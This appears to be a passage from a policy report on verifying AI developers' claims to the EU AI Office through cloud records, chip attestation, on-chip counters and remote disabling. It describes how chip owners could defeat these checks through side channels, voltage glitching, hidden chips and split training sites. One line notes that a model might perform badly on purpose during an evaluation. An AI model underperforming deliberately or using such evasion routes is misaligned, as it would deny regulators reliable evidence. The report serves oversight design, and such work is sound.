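Ansari's review rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. A mechanism is rated "deployable now" if working prototypes or products exist, "near-term" if only engineering work remains, "needs research" if the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if it is only a concept. Some mechanisms appear more than once because their variants differ.

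| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud records; classifiers with cooperative customers; rough power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspections | Refusing cloud access; export controls; licences based on reports |
| Near-term | Classifiers that resist evasion; customer identity checks; location checks in software; chip registry | Attestation with commercial products | Limits on networks outside the chip; controls on chipmaking equipment |
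| Needs research | On-chip counters | Attested AI jobs; replay; FlexHEG; attestation that resists governments | Off-switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Network limits built into chips; remote disabling, for political reasons |

These ratings are one person's judgments of published work. The "needs research" rating for attested AI jobs looks too low for evaluations, because Schnabl and colleagues had a working prototype in 2025 and eight-chip protection is now sold commercially. The rating still seems right for a complete frontier training run.

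On-chip mechanisms will take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, the chips would be ready between mid-2028 and early 2031, and widespread enough between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Ansari argues that governments can require such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and estimates that this period could end between about 2032 and 2036. The dates are rough, but a regulator that wants on-chip counters in the 2030s needs to fund a prototype before then.

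### Attacks by the chip's owner

Confidential computing mainly protects a customer from the data centre's operator. But the company a regulator wants to check may own the chips and have years to take them apart. Past trusted execution environments have also had serious flaws. For example, researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, partly through side channels, which are clues such as timing and power use that reveal what a processor is doing.

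Ansari's answer is to match the protection to the attacker:

- **A company avoiding a rule** will mostly look for weaknesses in software. Signed firmware and secure boot make this hard.
- **A well-funded criminal group** can measure side channels or disturb a chip's voltage to make it skip a check. The protection has to make such attacks cost more than they gain.
- **A government** can open a chip in a laboratory and alter its circuits. It can't easily do this to thousands of chips, so the greater danger is a back door inserted during design or manufacture.

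As with location checks, it is enough for tampering to leave traces. This standard is reasonable for the AI Office because it mostly deals with companies. The evidence is stronger when the developer rents its chips, because the developer would need the cloud company's help to open them.

Readers of an audit must still trust the chip's manufacturer, because every signature depends on the manufacturer's keys. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which signature to believe. But the model would then be in several protected environments, and a flaw in any one of them could expose it.

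### Trade secrets and remote switches

Detailed monitoring could reveal a developer's methods. A replay is the most intrusive technique because the inspector's computer needs the weights, the code and the data. Attestation and FlexHEG can reduce what the regulator sees to a single answer, such as "below 10^25 FLOP". But if that answer looks wrong, the regulator must request the underlying records to learn much more. Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification incompatible. A sensible compromise in the EU would be for the regulator to accept the short answer routinely and make a formal information request when it has reason to doubt that answer.

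The political objection to remote disabling is harder to answer. One design would give each chip a licence that expires. If nobody renewed it, the chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Whoever issues the licences could disable data centres in other countries, including ones that hospitals and banks depend on. American companies design most advanced chips, so many governments would see this as American control over their infrastructure.

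Petrie and colleagues would let several governments share the decision, which would require a majority or all of them to agree. Nobody has worked out in detail who would take part or what would happen if one government did not respond.

A regulator can verify statements without being able to switch chips off, and keeping the two functions separate would make verification easier to accept. However, requiring firmware updates can also create a remote off switch. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working if their owner does not install an update every three months or so. This would keep security fixes current, but whoever signs the updates could disable the chips by withholding one. A chip designed only for verification could instead stop signing new statements after a missed update but otherwise keep working.

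### Hidden chips and scattered training

A chip's evidence is useful only if the regulator knows that the chip exists. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could keep monitored chips under control, but that hidden ones would become harder to find as smaller facilities become sufficient for dangerous models. They cite Epoch AI, which searched public sources and located large facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner, but this does not show where those chips are.

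The example run used 8,192 chips, or 0.04% of that total. It needed about 10 megawatts, which is roughly the size above which satellite images reliably reveal a data centre. If the run were split between two 5-megawatt sites, they might go unnoticed.

Training across distant sites is also becoming easier. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. The sites training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which left little network traffic to detect. It is uncertain whether such methods can produce the most advanced models.

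These limits matter more for an international treaty than for the AI Act. A government that breaks a treaty can use military secrecy to hide a data centre, but a company that sells a model in the EU has suppliers, invoices and electricity bills, as well as employees who can report it. It can also be fined for a false answer. The AI Office could compare the company's purchase records with the list of chips that supplied evidence, and ask about any chips missing from the list.

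### What a provider could offer the AI Office today

| Statement | Evidence available now | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip-hours and power data sent directly by the cloud company, together with run logs | Work on other chips; how much of the work counts |
| Training data | Dated hashes of the datasets; saved snapshots for a trial replay | Whether the developer used other data |
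| Evaluation of the released model | Attested test on one server | Whether the test was good or the model performed badly on purpose |
| Protection of the weights | Log of attested key releases | Copies outside the protected environment |

A developer can provide the evidence on compute with existing technology. It could authorise its cloud company to send the records straight to the AI Office, which would make them harder to alter. If the developer has its own data centre, an outside inspector could compare the chips in the racks with purchase records and meter readings.

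An attested evaluation would be the most useful addition. The example model takes up 380 gigabytes, so it fits inside one protected server with eight B200 chips, which have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. A slowdown of 1 to 3% would hardly change computing costs. The provider could put the model's hash in its documentation and in the Model Report. After release, the AI Office could ask for an attestation from the live service at a time of its choosing and check that the hash is the same.

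Companies already use this kind of protection on a large scale. Nvidia says its chips support Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes some iPhone users' AI requests on servers that Apple's devices can verify. Nvidia now offers model developers a version for rented servers that a single customer controls completely. But Nvidia warns that the technology "does not certify a workload by itself", so the AI Office would have to decide which software counts as approved and who inspects it.

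Such evidence would be strong enough for a company that wants to prove it is honest, but weaker against a determined government. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 further mechanisms for monitoring models in use. Fifteen have a technical basis in commercial products, but none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

A good first trial would be an outside evaluator's test of a model's hacking ability. The evaluator wants to keep its tasks out of future training data, and the developer wants to keep a version of the model with few safeguards on its own servers. At present, either the evaluator usually has to trust the developer with the tasks, or the developer has to trust the evaluator with the model.
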